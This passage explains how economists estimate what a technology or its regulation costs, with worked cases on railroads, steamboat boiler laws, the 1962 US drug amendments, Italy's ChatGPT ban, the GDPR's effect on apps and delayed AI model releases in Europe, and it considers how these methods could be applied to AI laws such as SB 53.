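Inputs fall so far because, in the model, people leave or never arrive until the remaining workers are as well off as they were with railroads, which requires a population 66 percent smaller. With the population held at its actual level, the productivity loss is only 5.5 percent, although real wages fall by a third. The eightfold difference from the earlier estimates depends on assumptions about misallocation and migration. The losses below, from Hornbeck and Rotemberg's alternative calculations, exclude the roughly 3 percent from freight costs or land values.

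| Where inputs are misallocated | Population without railroads | Productivity loss, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 66% smaller | 26.7% |
| Manufacturing only | Adjusts until workers are as well off | 16.5% |
| Whole economy | 33% smaller | 14% |
| Whole economy | Unchanged | 5.5% |
| Nowhere | Any | 0% |

Fogel defended the social saving as an upper limit on the grounds that ignoring the response of demand made railroads look more valuable than they were. That defence also fails if resources are misallocated and the activity that cheap transport encourages is worth more than it costs, because a stronger response of demand then means a larger gain. Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation Infrastructure Investments*, rejects social savings as a meaningful upper bound for this reason.

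### Which assumptions the data can test

Hornbeck and Rotemberg could test the link between market access and growth. Companies may have built lines where they expected growth anyway, which would make railroads look too valuable. Market access helps with this problem because a county's market access also changes when someone builds a line hundreds of miles away. The results were similar after they controlled for track in and near each county, and similar but less precise when they relied on the fact that counties with good water transport had less to gain from railroads. The model also holds fixed the gaps between what inputs added and what they cost, and in the census data these gaps did not change systematically as market access rose.

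The size of the gaps is less certain. The census did not record how much an extra worker added to a factory's output, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg inferred it from average costs, assuming that doubling a factory's inputs would double its output. An expense missing from the records, such as an owner's unpaid work, would make the gap look larger than it was. They had no detailed spending data for farms, so they assumed that farms had the same gaps as factories in the same county. Removing that assumption cuts the estimate from 26.7 to 16.5 percent.

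No data can show how many people would have moved to an America without railroads. The closest evidence is that, within a decade of a change in market access, workers inside the country made about 77 percent of the moves the model predicts. If immigration had responded in the same proportion, the loss would be 20 percent. But moves within the country are a poor guide to immigration from abroad. The estimate also covers only the United States. The loss to the world would have been smaller, because would-be immigrants who stayed in Europe would have produced something there.

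The published margin of error reflects little of this uncertainty. Hornbeck and Rotemberg report a 99 percent confidence interval of 24.7 to 26.9 percent, calculated by repeatedly resampling the factory data. The interval covers uncertainty about the measured gaps but not the choice between a shrinking population and a fixed one, which changes the answer by 21 percentage points, about ten times the interval's width.

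### Estimating the cost of a delayed AI model

To apply this method to AI, a researcher would replace the map of routes with a record of which firms could use which models, when and at what price. Part of this record would come from release dates and price lists by country, and part from legal restrictions, such as the June 2026 order that barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. The researcher would also need surveys or developers' billing records to learn what work each sector uses AI for.

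The formula would also have to change. Adding up cities works because each has its own customers, but two similar AI models do the same tasks, so a firm with both is little better off than a firm with one. A better measure would be the cost of doing a firm's tasks with the cheapest model that can handle them, much as Donaldson and Hornbeck used only the cheapest route.

Finding enough variation would be harder. Railroads reached different counties over several decades, and Hornbeck and Rotemberg had 1,802 counties to compare. A new AI model often goes on sale in most countries at once. The remaining variation would come from the few countries where it was late or blocked, and from the kinds of work that firms do. Law firms would gain more from a better language model than farms would, but they differ from farms in so many other ways that comparing them would be much less fair than comparing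 neighbouring counties in Illinois.

Even a good estimate of the relative effect would not give the national loss. If firms with the new model mostly take customers from firms without it, the relative effect could be large and the aggregate effect close to zero. The researcher would have to assume how much total activity the model adds, and how much more that activity is worth than it costs. Suppose a three-month delay leaves businesses using 0.5 percent fewer inputs, and total revenue is 1.6 times GDP. If the activity is worth 20 cents more than it costs per dollar of revenue, the loss is 0.2 × 0.005 × 1.6, or 0.16 percent of the quarter's output. If it is worth 10 cents more, the loss is 0.08 percent.

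The assumption about total inputs matters as much here as it did for railroads. A three-month delay would lead few people to move to another country and would hardly change the number of AI chips in the world. Workers and computing power that would have gone to the delayed model would mostly go to something else. The calculation with a fixed population is therefore the better guide, and it gave a much smaller loss.

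Removing a technology from a model is also a poor way to estimate the effect of delaying it. Hornbeck and Rotemberg came closer to modelling a delay when they froze the railroad network at earlier dates. Productivity in 1890 would have been 2.6 percent lower with only the lines that existed in 1880, and 9.9 percent lower with only those of 1870. Both calculations let the population shrink. Missing ten years of construction lowered productivity about a tenth as much as having no railroads at all.

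Railroads may be a misleading precedent for AI in one way. Hornbeck and Rotemberg assume that removing railroads would not have made factories worse at turning inputs into output, and their regressions support this, since market access had little effect on that kind of efficiency. AI models, however, can help build their successors, so a researcher would have to assume how much each model contributes to the next, and that assumption could affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

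A developer's lost revenue would also be an unreliable measure of the economy's loss from a delay. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that investment in railroads returned 48 percent a year to society, and that the railroad companies kept only 7 percent of this return. If AI developers also keep a small share, their losses from a delay would be much smaller than everyone else's.

Like the social saving, the method would count a criminal group's use of an AI model as a gain, because the victims' losses do not appear in the group's accounts.

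## Comparing a law's aftermath with the earlier trend

Most technologies spread gradually, but a law takes effect on a particular date. An evaluator can fit a trend to the years before that date, extend it forward, and treat the gap between the trend and what happened as the law's effect. This requires far less than the models in the previous section, only a series of outcome measurements that starts well before the law. It also doesn't require an unaffected place for comparison, which helps when a law covers a whole country.

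Epidemiologists call the method an interrupted time series. A common formula is:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since the law

"After" is 0 before the law and 1 from then on. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is any jump when the law begins, and β₃ is any change in slope afterwards. The baseline is the first two terms alone, extended past the date the law begins.

Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on January 10, 2005. Their data covered 59 months, with 600 to 1,100 hospital admissions for acute coronary events each month. After the ban, the admission rate was 11 percent below the earlier trend. The case suits the method well because the ban started on a single day, the risk from other people's smoke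 fades quickly, and the monthly counts were large enough for a modest change to be visible.

The method depends on three assumptions that nobody can check directly, which *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) sets out. First, the expectation of the law must not have changed the earlier trend. If smokers stock up before a cigarette tax, sales climb in the last months, and extending that climb makes the later fall look too large. Second, the trend must be one that would have continued without the law. If anything else changed at the same time, including the way officials record the outcome, its effect is mixed into the estimate of the law's effect. Third, the fitted line must have the right shape, because a straight line fitted to a curved trend gives wrong predictions beyond the data.

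Selection can also distort the earlier trend. Economists noticed that people's earnings tended to dip just before they joined job training programmes, because they joined in response to losing a job. Projecting that dip forward makes the training look more effective than it was. Estimates of a safety law's effect carry a similar risk, since legislators often act after a run of disasters, and an unusually bad run tends to end even without a law.

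Baicker and Svoronos checked the trend method against an experiment. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The winners went to hospital emergency departments substantially more often than the losers. Baicker and Svoronos then compared the winners only with their own earlier trend, as an evaluator without a lottery would have had to do, and found a large and statistically significant fall in visits. The method did better in an earlier check by Atle Fretheim and colleagues, who reanalysed nine randomised trials of changes at health facilities, such as computer prompts for doctors. Its results largely agreed with those of the trials in eight cases. Baicker and Svoronos suspect that small local changes suit the method better than laws covering a whole population, because fewer other things happen at the same time.

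### Steamboat boilers, 1825 to 1860

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Congress responded that year with the first federal safety regulation. The law was weak because an inspector's only pay was $5 per inspection from the boat's owner, and it set no standard for boilers to meet. In 1852 Congress created a federal inspection service for passenger boats. The new law capped a boiler's working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required inspectors to test every boiler each year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors could also license engineers and pilots.

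Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, compiled yearly counts of boiler explosions on the Mississippi and its tributaries (the western rivers) from 1825 to 1860. They divided each year's count by person-miles (one passenger or crew member carried one mile). They give rates per million person-miles, but the numbers are easier to read per billion.

The simplest baseline is the average of the years between the two laws. The annual rate averaged 9.3 explosions per billion person-miles in 1839–52 and 2.3 in 1853–60, so it was 75 percent lower after the 1852 law.

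But travel had been getting safer since the 1820s. A straight line fitted to the natural logarithms of the 28 annual rates from 1825 to 1852 has a slope of −0.072, a fall of about 7 percent a year. Extending that line gives predicted rates that fall from 5.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 to 3.3 in 1860 and average 4.3. The actual rate of 2.3 is 46 percent below that average, so a large part of the apparent effect was a decline already under way.

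The choice of starting year also matters. A trend line through 1839–52 alone falls only 2 percent a year, and the later record is 67 percent below it. Langlois and colleagues projected from the years before the 1852 law, allowing for the boats' age and crowding, and their projection lies between the two trend lines.

| Baseline for 1853–60 | Expected rate per billion person-miles | Expected explosions | Actual rate is lower by |
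|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 1839–52 | 9.3 | 192 | 75% |
| Trend of 1839–52 | 7.0 | 144 | 67% |
| Projection by Langlois and colleagues | 6.4 | 131 | 64% |
| Trend of 1825–52 | 4.3 | 88 | 46% |
| Actual record | 2.3 | 47 | |

Multiplying each year's rate by that year's traffic gives the number of explosions. There were only 47 in the eight years, ranging from 3 to 10 a year. Chance would typically move a total of 47 by about seven either way, which is not enough to reach 88. An evaluator at the end of 1854 would have been less sure, with 15 explosions so far against the 24 expected from the long trend.

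The 46 percent is probably too low because a few early years make the long trend steeper. In 1825, for example, traffic was so light that four explosions produced a rate of 80 per billion. The trend line was already too low before the law, averaging 6.8 for 1848–52 when the actual rate was 8.2.

The earlier trend accounts for almost all of the fall in the rate after the 1838 law. The average rate fell by 73 percent from 1825–38 to 1839–52, but a line fitted to 1825–38 and extended over the next 14 years averages 9.5 per billion, against an actual 9.3. The drop after 1852 was almost the same, so comparing only averages would make the feeble 1838 law look as effective as the strict 1852 one.

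Langlois and colleagues reached the same view by regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. Their variables were time, the average age of the fleet, the number of people per boat and a marker for the years after each law. The marker for the 1838 law was never statistically significant, and they dropped it. The marker for 1853–60 corresponds to about 65 percent fewer explosions and 83 percent fewer deaths per person-mile than the other variables would predict.

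When they tried false dates for the law, they found no effect using 1848 or 1850, and a weaker effect using 1854 or 1856 than using the true date. They also tested whether the relationship between explosions and the other variables changed after 1851. They report a test statistic of 5.31, where anything above 2.71 counts as a change. The sums they print give about 3.9, which is still above 2.71.

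These checks put the change at about the right time, but they can't identify its cause. Most explosions happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. In the years just before 1852, owners widely adopted the "doctor" pump, which kept working at the dock. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850, and wrought iron replaced brittle cast iron in boiler ends. If these improvements were still spreading in the 1850s, an estimate based on the earlier trend would include some of their benefit in the law's effect. The law may also have sped up their adoption, because it required an adequate supply of feed water.

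Langlois and colleagues concluded that the 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect and that the pressure tests were probably the main reason. They also suggested that federally funded research might have done more for safety than regulation did. After an explosion on the Helen McGregor killed some 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers. Its researchers blew some up in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report. Boatmen had little chance of learning its contents until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a new report that included long extracts from it.

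The claim about research is a conjecture, since the regressions include no variable for research. The pamphlet began to circulate widely only three years before the 1852 law, so either could explain a fall in explosions during the 1850s. If the pamphlet did prevent explosions, the estimates above overstate the law's effect.

### The 1962 drug amendments

Economists have used the same method to estimate how much a safety law slowed innovation. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in several countries, Congress amended the law on new medicines. Companies already had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug was safe, and the amendments also required them to prove that it worked. The FDA gained control over trials in humans, and drugs were no longer approved automatically if the agency failed to act within 60 days. American companies introduced 233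 new chemical entities (compounds never sold before) in 1957–61, 93 in 1962–66 and 76 in 1967–71.

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by the economist Sam Peltzman, contains the best-known estimate of what would have happened without the law. Peltzman predicted the number of new drugs from demand instead of extending the earlier trend. According to Klein and Tabarrok's *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, his model had three variables, and the most important was the size of the prescription drug market two years earlier. A large market gave companies a reason to invest, and a drug took roughly two years to develop before 1962. The model fitted the record for 1948–62 well, and Peltzman then applied it to the market figures for later years.

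The model predicted 41 new drugs a year, but companies introduced 16. Peltzman attributed the whole difference, a fall of about 60 percent, to the amendments.

The law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, so losing 25 drugs a year would have done no harm if they were useless. Peltzman therefore examined how hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association had rated new drugs. These raters had judged only a small fraction ineffective, both before and after 1962. He weighed the useful drugs that patients never got against the money they no longer wasted on useless ones. Mulligan (2021) reports in *Peltzman Revisited* that the net cost to consumers was comparable to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on their drug purchases.

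The weak point is attributing the gap to the law. Peltzman's model accounted for companies' incentives to look for drugs but not for how hard drugs were to find. Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner, argued in the 1970s that the easy discoveries were running out. Antibiotics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure had arrived in quick succession after the war, and new drugs were becoming scarcer in England, France and Germany too.

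Stanley Lebergott offered another explanation. After thalidomide, doctors would hesitate to prescribe an untried drug and companies would hesitate to stake their reputations on one, even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". If so, the tragedy was a confounder, because it had also prompted the law. Others pointed out that the science of testing for toxic effects had advanced, and that companies would have adopted the new, costlier tests anyway to protect themselves from lawsuits.

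Martin Baily used American data to try to separate the law's effect from that of a shortage of discoveries. He took the number of drugs introduced in recent years as a sign of how far companies had exhausted the field. With data for 1954–69, both factors appeared to matter. But when Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) added five more years of data in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, the estimated effect of exhaustion shrank by more than nine-tenths and was no longer statistically significant.

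#### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison. It had a strong drug industry and had suffered from thalidomide, but did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. If discoveries were running out, they should have been running out in Britain too. For each country, they counted the new drugs that its laboratories discovered and its companies launched at home, per million dollars of research.

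| | 1960–61 | 1966–70 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.232 | 0.039 | about sixfold |
| Britain | 0.408 | 0.144 | about threefold |

If American productivity had fallen only as much as Britain's, it would have been about 0.082 in 1966–70. It was less than half that, so each new drug cost about 2.1 times as much research money as it would have with a decline like Britain's. Grabowski and colleagues ran regressions that used the British decline as the baseline for the United States, and found that the amendments had multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3. This was more than a third of the total increase.

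Something other than the American law was therefore making drugs harder to find, but it can't account for the whole American decline. If the amendments had no effect on total research spending, the money that produced 16 drugs a year at the higher cost would have produced roughly 29 to 37 at the lower one. The loss would then be about 13 to 21 drugs a year instead of Peltzman's 25. It would be larger if the law also discouraged companies from spending on research, which Grabowski and colleagues did not estimate.

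Britain was an imperfect comparison because it began reviewing drugs for safety before sale in 1963, and British companies that wanted American customers also had to satisfy the FDA. Both would make the British decline steeper and the estimated effect of the American law too small, as Grabowski and colleagues intended. A more serious limitation is that their British figures cover only two years before the American law.

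American companies also changed where they launched. *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) traced the American-discovered drugs that went on sale in Britain. In 1960–62, two-thirds of them had reached the United States first. By 1972–74 only 29 percent had, and most of the rest came to America later or had not arrived. A comparison that counted every drug sold in Britain would therefore include effects of the American law. Counting only drugs from British laboratories avoids most of this problem.

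#### What Mulligan added

Peltzman could not observe the drugs that companies failed to develop, so he had to infer their value. Mulligan studied two recent cases in which the missing products were easier to identify. One was generic drugs, which copy medicines that doctors have used for years, so delaying them does little to protect patients. The FDA approved 1,286 generics in the two years to April 2017 and 1,754 in the next two, after Congress and a new commissioner prioritized competition. Prescription drug prices rose 3.7 percent relative to other prices in the first period and fell 1.5 percent in the second. Mulligan concluded that consumers gained more from the extra competition than they lost from the weaker incentive to invent drugs.

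The price figures are a simple before-and-after comparison, and they don't fit the explanation well. Approvals dropped to 1,475 in the two years after April 2019, yet relative prices fell faster, by 5.1 percent.

The other case was the Covid-19 vaccines. Mulligan estimated that a six-month delay in approval would have cost the United States about $0.5 trillion in lives alone. Estimates that included the cost of avoiding infection ran from about $0.7 trillion to $2 trillion. These figures depend on assumptions about deaths and lost production, and they don't measure the effects of the 1962 law. The more lasting lesson is that an evaluator should consider what people do while a product is unavailable, as well as whether the rule blocked bad products. While people waited for a vaccine, schools closed and a fifth of adults skipped or delayed medical care for serious problems, and the FDA reviewed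 neither measure for safety or effectiveness. Likewise, a business that can't get a new AI model because of a safety law may use a less careful developer's model instead.

### Trying the method on AI laws

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether SB 53 slowed AI progress, and has quarterly scores on a capability index like Epoch AI's for the two years before the law. The index rises 3 points a quarter, and individual quarters typically land about 2 points above or below the trend line. Eight points give only a rough estimate of the slope, and any error in it grows as the line is extended. A year after the law, the 95 percent range for the projection is about 7.7 points either way. At 12 points a year, that is nearly eight months of progress, so the comparison could not detect a delay of two or three months.

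Using data from further back would help only if progress in those years followed the same trend, and AI progress has not been that steady. It sped up, for example, after developers began in late 2024 to release models trained to reason at length before answering. Suppose a similar advance arrives just after a law and would have raised progress from 12 points a year to 18, but the law reduces the gain by 3. The index then gains 15 points. Because the old trend predicts 12, a researcher using this method would conclude that the law sped up AI progress. A researcher could also make the opposite error and mistake the flattening of a nearly solved benchmark for the effect of a law, much as Peltzman's critics accused him of mistaking a shortage of discoveries for the effect of the FDA.

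Peltzman's remedy was to predict outcomes from their causes rather than from a time trend. For AI, the obvious causes are computing power and research effort, which models of capability trends use as inputs. But a law could change those as well. If SB 53 led a company to buy fewer chips, a baseline projected from its actual purchases would already include that effect, so comparing outcomes with the baseline would not show it.

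Even with a long and steady earlier trend, an evaluator could not separate the effects of the laws from one another. The European, state and federal measures described earlier have at least eight dates between August 2, 2025 and August 2, 2026. Baicker and Svoronos recommend at least 12 observations on each side of a single date, and SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months. Unlike the steamboat researchers, an evaluator would learn little from moving the supposed date of the law back or forward two years, because any other date would be close to another event.

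Narrower outcomes are more promising. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise evaluators to choose an outcome that responds quickly, such as smoking rates instead of lung cancer. For SB 53, that might be the number of days developers spend testing each model before release, or the share of releases that come with a published account of dangerous-capability tests. Researchers would also have to collect the figures for earlier releases and decide beforehand whether they expect a sudden jump or a gradual change. Otherwise, they could easily find a pattern in the data and build the theory around it.

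Incident reports would be a misleading measure, because SB 53's reporting duty would raise the number on record in 2026 even if the number of incidents stayed the same. By contrast, newspapers had been reporting boiler explosions long before Congress regulated boilers, which is one reason Langlois and colleagues could draw a trend through 1852.

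## Comparing regulated places and firms with others

A comparison with an earlier trend cannot separate a law's effect from the effects of other events at the same time. Adding a place without the law can help, because events that affected both places will also appear in that place's record. Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as the comparison when judging the American drug amendments. Researchers have since made similar comparisons for European privacy law, Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT and the release dates of AI models.

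### How the comparisons work

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group over the same period:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

In the invented example below, country P passes an AI law at the end of year 3, and countries Q and R do not. The figures are the percentage of firms that use advanced AI models.

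| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (law from year 4) | 10 | 14 | 20 | 24 |
| Q | 8 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| R | 16 | 26 | 38 | 58 |
| Average of Q and R | 12 | 18 | 26 | 38 |
| Three-quarters Q, one-quarter R | 10 | 14 | 20 | 28 |

Between years 3 and 4, use rose by 4 points in P and by an average of 12 points in Q and R. The difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is therefore 4 − 12 = −8 points.

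That answer assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law P's figure would have risen by as much as the average of the others. Nobody can check this for year 4, but the trends weren't parallel in the earlier years, when the average rose by 6 points and then by 8, while P rose by 4 and then by 6. P was already falling behind before the law, so the −8 overstates the effect.

Researchers can also assume that trends are parallel in points or in percentages, and the two assumptions give different answers. P and Q both rose by 4 points, so with Q alone as the comparison, assuming parallel trends in points gives an effect of zero. But Q grew by 29 percent, and P would have reached 25.7 if it had grown at the same rate, which makes the effect −1.7 points. The choice matters a great deal for AI because its use is growing quickly from very different starting levels.

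Synthetic control is an alternative when no single place, and no simple average, has moved in step with the treated one. The baseline is a weighted average of the untreated places:

baseline for P in a given year = (weight of Q × Q's figure) + (weight of R × R's figure)

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The researcher chooses the weights that best reproduce P's record before the law. Here, weights of three-quarters and one-quarter reproduce it exactly. They give a baseline of 28 for year 4 and an effect of −4 points, half the first estimate. Real records rarely match this well, and a close match over a few years can be luck. The method also fails for a place more extreme than all the others. If P had started at 50 percent, no mixture of Q and R could have matched it.

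Researchers check both methods with placebo tests, which apply the same calculation where there should be no effect. They might assume that the law began a year earlier, much as the steamboat researchers tried false dates, or that Q passed it instead of P. If these false assumptions produce gaps as large as the real one, the real gap is weak evidence that the law had an effect. With synthetic control, researchers usually repeat the calculation for every untreated place and rank the gaps. If the treated place has the largest gap among 25 places, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 25, or 4 percent. With only five places the probability is 20 percent, so even the largest gap would be weak evidence.

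### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, objecting that OpenAI had no legal basis for mass collection of personal data to train its models. OpenAI cut off its Italian users, responded to the authority's concerns and restored access on April 28. The ban suits these methods well because it was sudden enough that few people could have prepared for it, and neighbouring countries kept access.

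*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It reported that software releases, which are packaged versions ready for others to install, fell by about 50 percent in Italy in the first two working days of the country's ChatGPT ban and then recovered. About 2.4 percent of users published a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points.

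The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only in releases. Kreitmeir and Raschky tested four measures of activity in two groups of users over those two days, and one of the eight results was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

They replaced the paper a year later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the ban. Leaving out some adjustments for weekdays and trends, their formula was:

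output of user i on day t = αᵢ + λₜ + β × Dᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is the user's normal level of output and λₜ is anything that affected all users on that day, such as an approaching holiday. Dᵢₜ is 1 for Italian users after the ban and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the ban.

The overall fall in output disappeared. On an average day 23 percent of users recorded some output, and the ban's estimated effect on this share was +0.6 percentage points (standard error 0.8), which is indistinguishable from zero. Less experienced users, those with accounts created since 2017, became 1.9 points more likely to record some output, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they could not recognise. The main sign of harm was that Italian users became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug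 or task).

Kreitmeir and Raschky ran two placebo tests, moving the start of the ban a week earlier in one and to the week before Easter 2022 in the other. The estimated effects were small and mostly insignificant in both. Dropping each comparison country in turn also made little difference.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that a few days are too short a window because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before Italy's ban, four during it and four after. They measured productivity by counting new projects, code updates and proposed changes, and found that Italian users' productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the ban. These users averaged about six such actions a week, so each lost roughly one and a half actions over the month. They also took up 8.4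 percent fewer new programming languages. After OpenAI restored access, knowledge sharing, which includes reviewing other people's code and joining discussions, rose by 9.6 percent.

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that inexperienced programmers did better without ChatGPT, while Bonabi and colleagues found that they gained the most productivity from having it. Both could be right if novices did better for a few days and then ran into problems they could not solve alone. The studies also measure output differently, since one records whether a user did anything on a given day and the other counts how much they did. A longer study window also leaves more time for something else to affect Italy and not France. The end of the ban helps check for this, because a measure that fell when access ended and recovered when it returned would be much stronger evidence than a single change, though the three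 main figures from Bonabi and colleagues come from different moments.

Neither study measures what ChatGPT was worth to programmers, because other AI tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, remained available and some people evaded the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) applied synthetic control to daily data from 25 EU countries and found that Italians sharply increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. Evaluators of the ban should count this evasion as part of its effect, but anyone estimating the technology's value should try to exclude it.

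### The GDPR and the missing apps

The Italian authority blocked ChatGPT while investigating whether OpenAI complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR, which took effect on May 25, 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps normally left the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. In all, about a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

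The fall in new apps probably mattered more than the loss of existing ones, which accounted for only about 3 percent of total use. Developers are poor at predicting which apps will succeed, so a fall in new apps removes hits as well as failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues put these figures into a model of consumer demand and estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce consumer surplus from apps by 32 percent. They did not put a value on the gain in privacy.

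Janßen and colleagues wanted to compare the EU with a region the GDPR had not affected, but they concluded that there was none. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Israel, the figures ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. Comparing the EU with these countries would put the law's effect on departures at roughly zero. The researchers instead inferred that the GDPR had affected apps everywhere, since it covers any firm that handles the data of people in the EU. They therefore relied on a before-and-after study, backed by other evidence. Apps that requested sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that did not. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app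 because of the new requirements and costs.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) attributed the loss of a third of all apps to Google rather than the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support a recent version of Android, and in 2018 it began removing outdated apps for the first time in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the store's revenue, so a European law seems unlikely to have caused so many apps to disappear.

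Both explanations predict similar losses in every country, so comparing countries cannot distinguish them. The evidence on sensitive permissions cannot either, because Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. Apple's App Store is more informative, since the GDPR applied there but Google's purge did not. It lost about a tenth of its apps after the law took effect, continuing an earlier decline, so Google's purge probably caused much of the mass departure from Google's store. But the number of new apps fell by about half on both stores, which Google's policies cannot explain. The fall in new apps is the more credible finding, although the GDPR may have caused only part of it, since there was no untreated group for comparison.

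Researchers can also study a law that reaches everywhere by comparing firms that it affects to different degrees. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes a study of the GDPR that covered 61 countries. Firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost 8 percent of their profits and 2 percent of their sales on average. If their costs had fallen in line with their sales, profits would also have fallen by only 2 percent, so most of the loss seems to have come from higher costs or lower prices. Small technology firms lost more, and large IT service providers showed no significant decline. These effects are measured relative to less exposed firms, so they overstate the loss to the whole economy if those firms won some of the exposed firms' customers.

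### AI models that reached Europe late

Studies of apps and programmers provide only indirect evidence about rules for AI developers. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a report from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides more direct evidence. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and uses the American release as the baseline for the EU and the UK.

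| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in access to the model ranked best at the time | 71 days, for one version of one model | None |

The 71-day delay affected the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time. Even this delay was partial, because developers in the EU could build products on the model from the same day as developers in the US.

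GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Nine seemed to have another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The total of 68 is close to 11 percent plus 7 percent of 375, so it apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both places. Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text-only models.

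GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. This is only weak evidence that the Act does not have these effects, because its duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable. Delays had also become less common. In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in Europe, although they limited a few other models, such as Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. GovAI suggested that American national security policy might now be a greater obstacle to European access than European regulation.

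The study has an unusually good baseline, because American release dates are on record and the model released in Europe is the same product. John Lidiard, one of the study's co-authors, told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should take such delays into account when they design AI rules. That is reasonable, since European businesses lose something when they get a model ten weeks late. But a count of releases is a poor measure of how much they lose, because it gives a minor update the same weight as the best model in the world.

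The study measures access in Europe, not the pace of AI development. Suppose a European law led a developer to test a new model for an extra 30 days, and the developer then released it everywhere at once. The model would be a month late in both America and Europe, but GovAI's method would record no delay because the gap between them would be zero. Conversely, a company could withhold a model from Europe for a year without slowing its research.

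GovAI's conclusions about what caused the delays are less certain than its dates, because it had to rely on public sources. Markeviciute notes that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules for late or missing products. A company that opposes those rules has a reason to blame them for a delay it would have had anyway, perhaps because of a chip shortage. Some companies may not disclose their legal doubts, which would lead GovAI to count too few regulatory cases. Internal records would help identify the causes, as would observing the effects of rule changes. In July 2026 the European Parliament was considering amendments to make data rules more workable for AI. If data protection was the obstacle and the amendments pass, models that handle images and audio should start to arrive sooner relative to text-only models.

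### Rules and uncertainty about rules

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen argue that the evidence is mixed on whether technology regulation harms innovation, but consistently shows that firms invest less when they don't know what the rules will be or how officials will enforce them. Waiting is sensible when an investment is hard to reverse and its legality may become clear within a year. In one study of American medical devices, the first product of a new kind took about a third longer to approve than later ones, and the delay shrank when regulators published clear guidance. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, goes further and argues that well-designed AI rules often speed up innovation.

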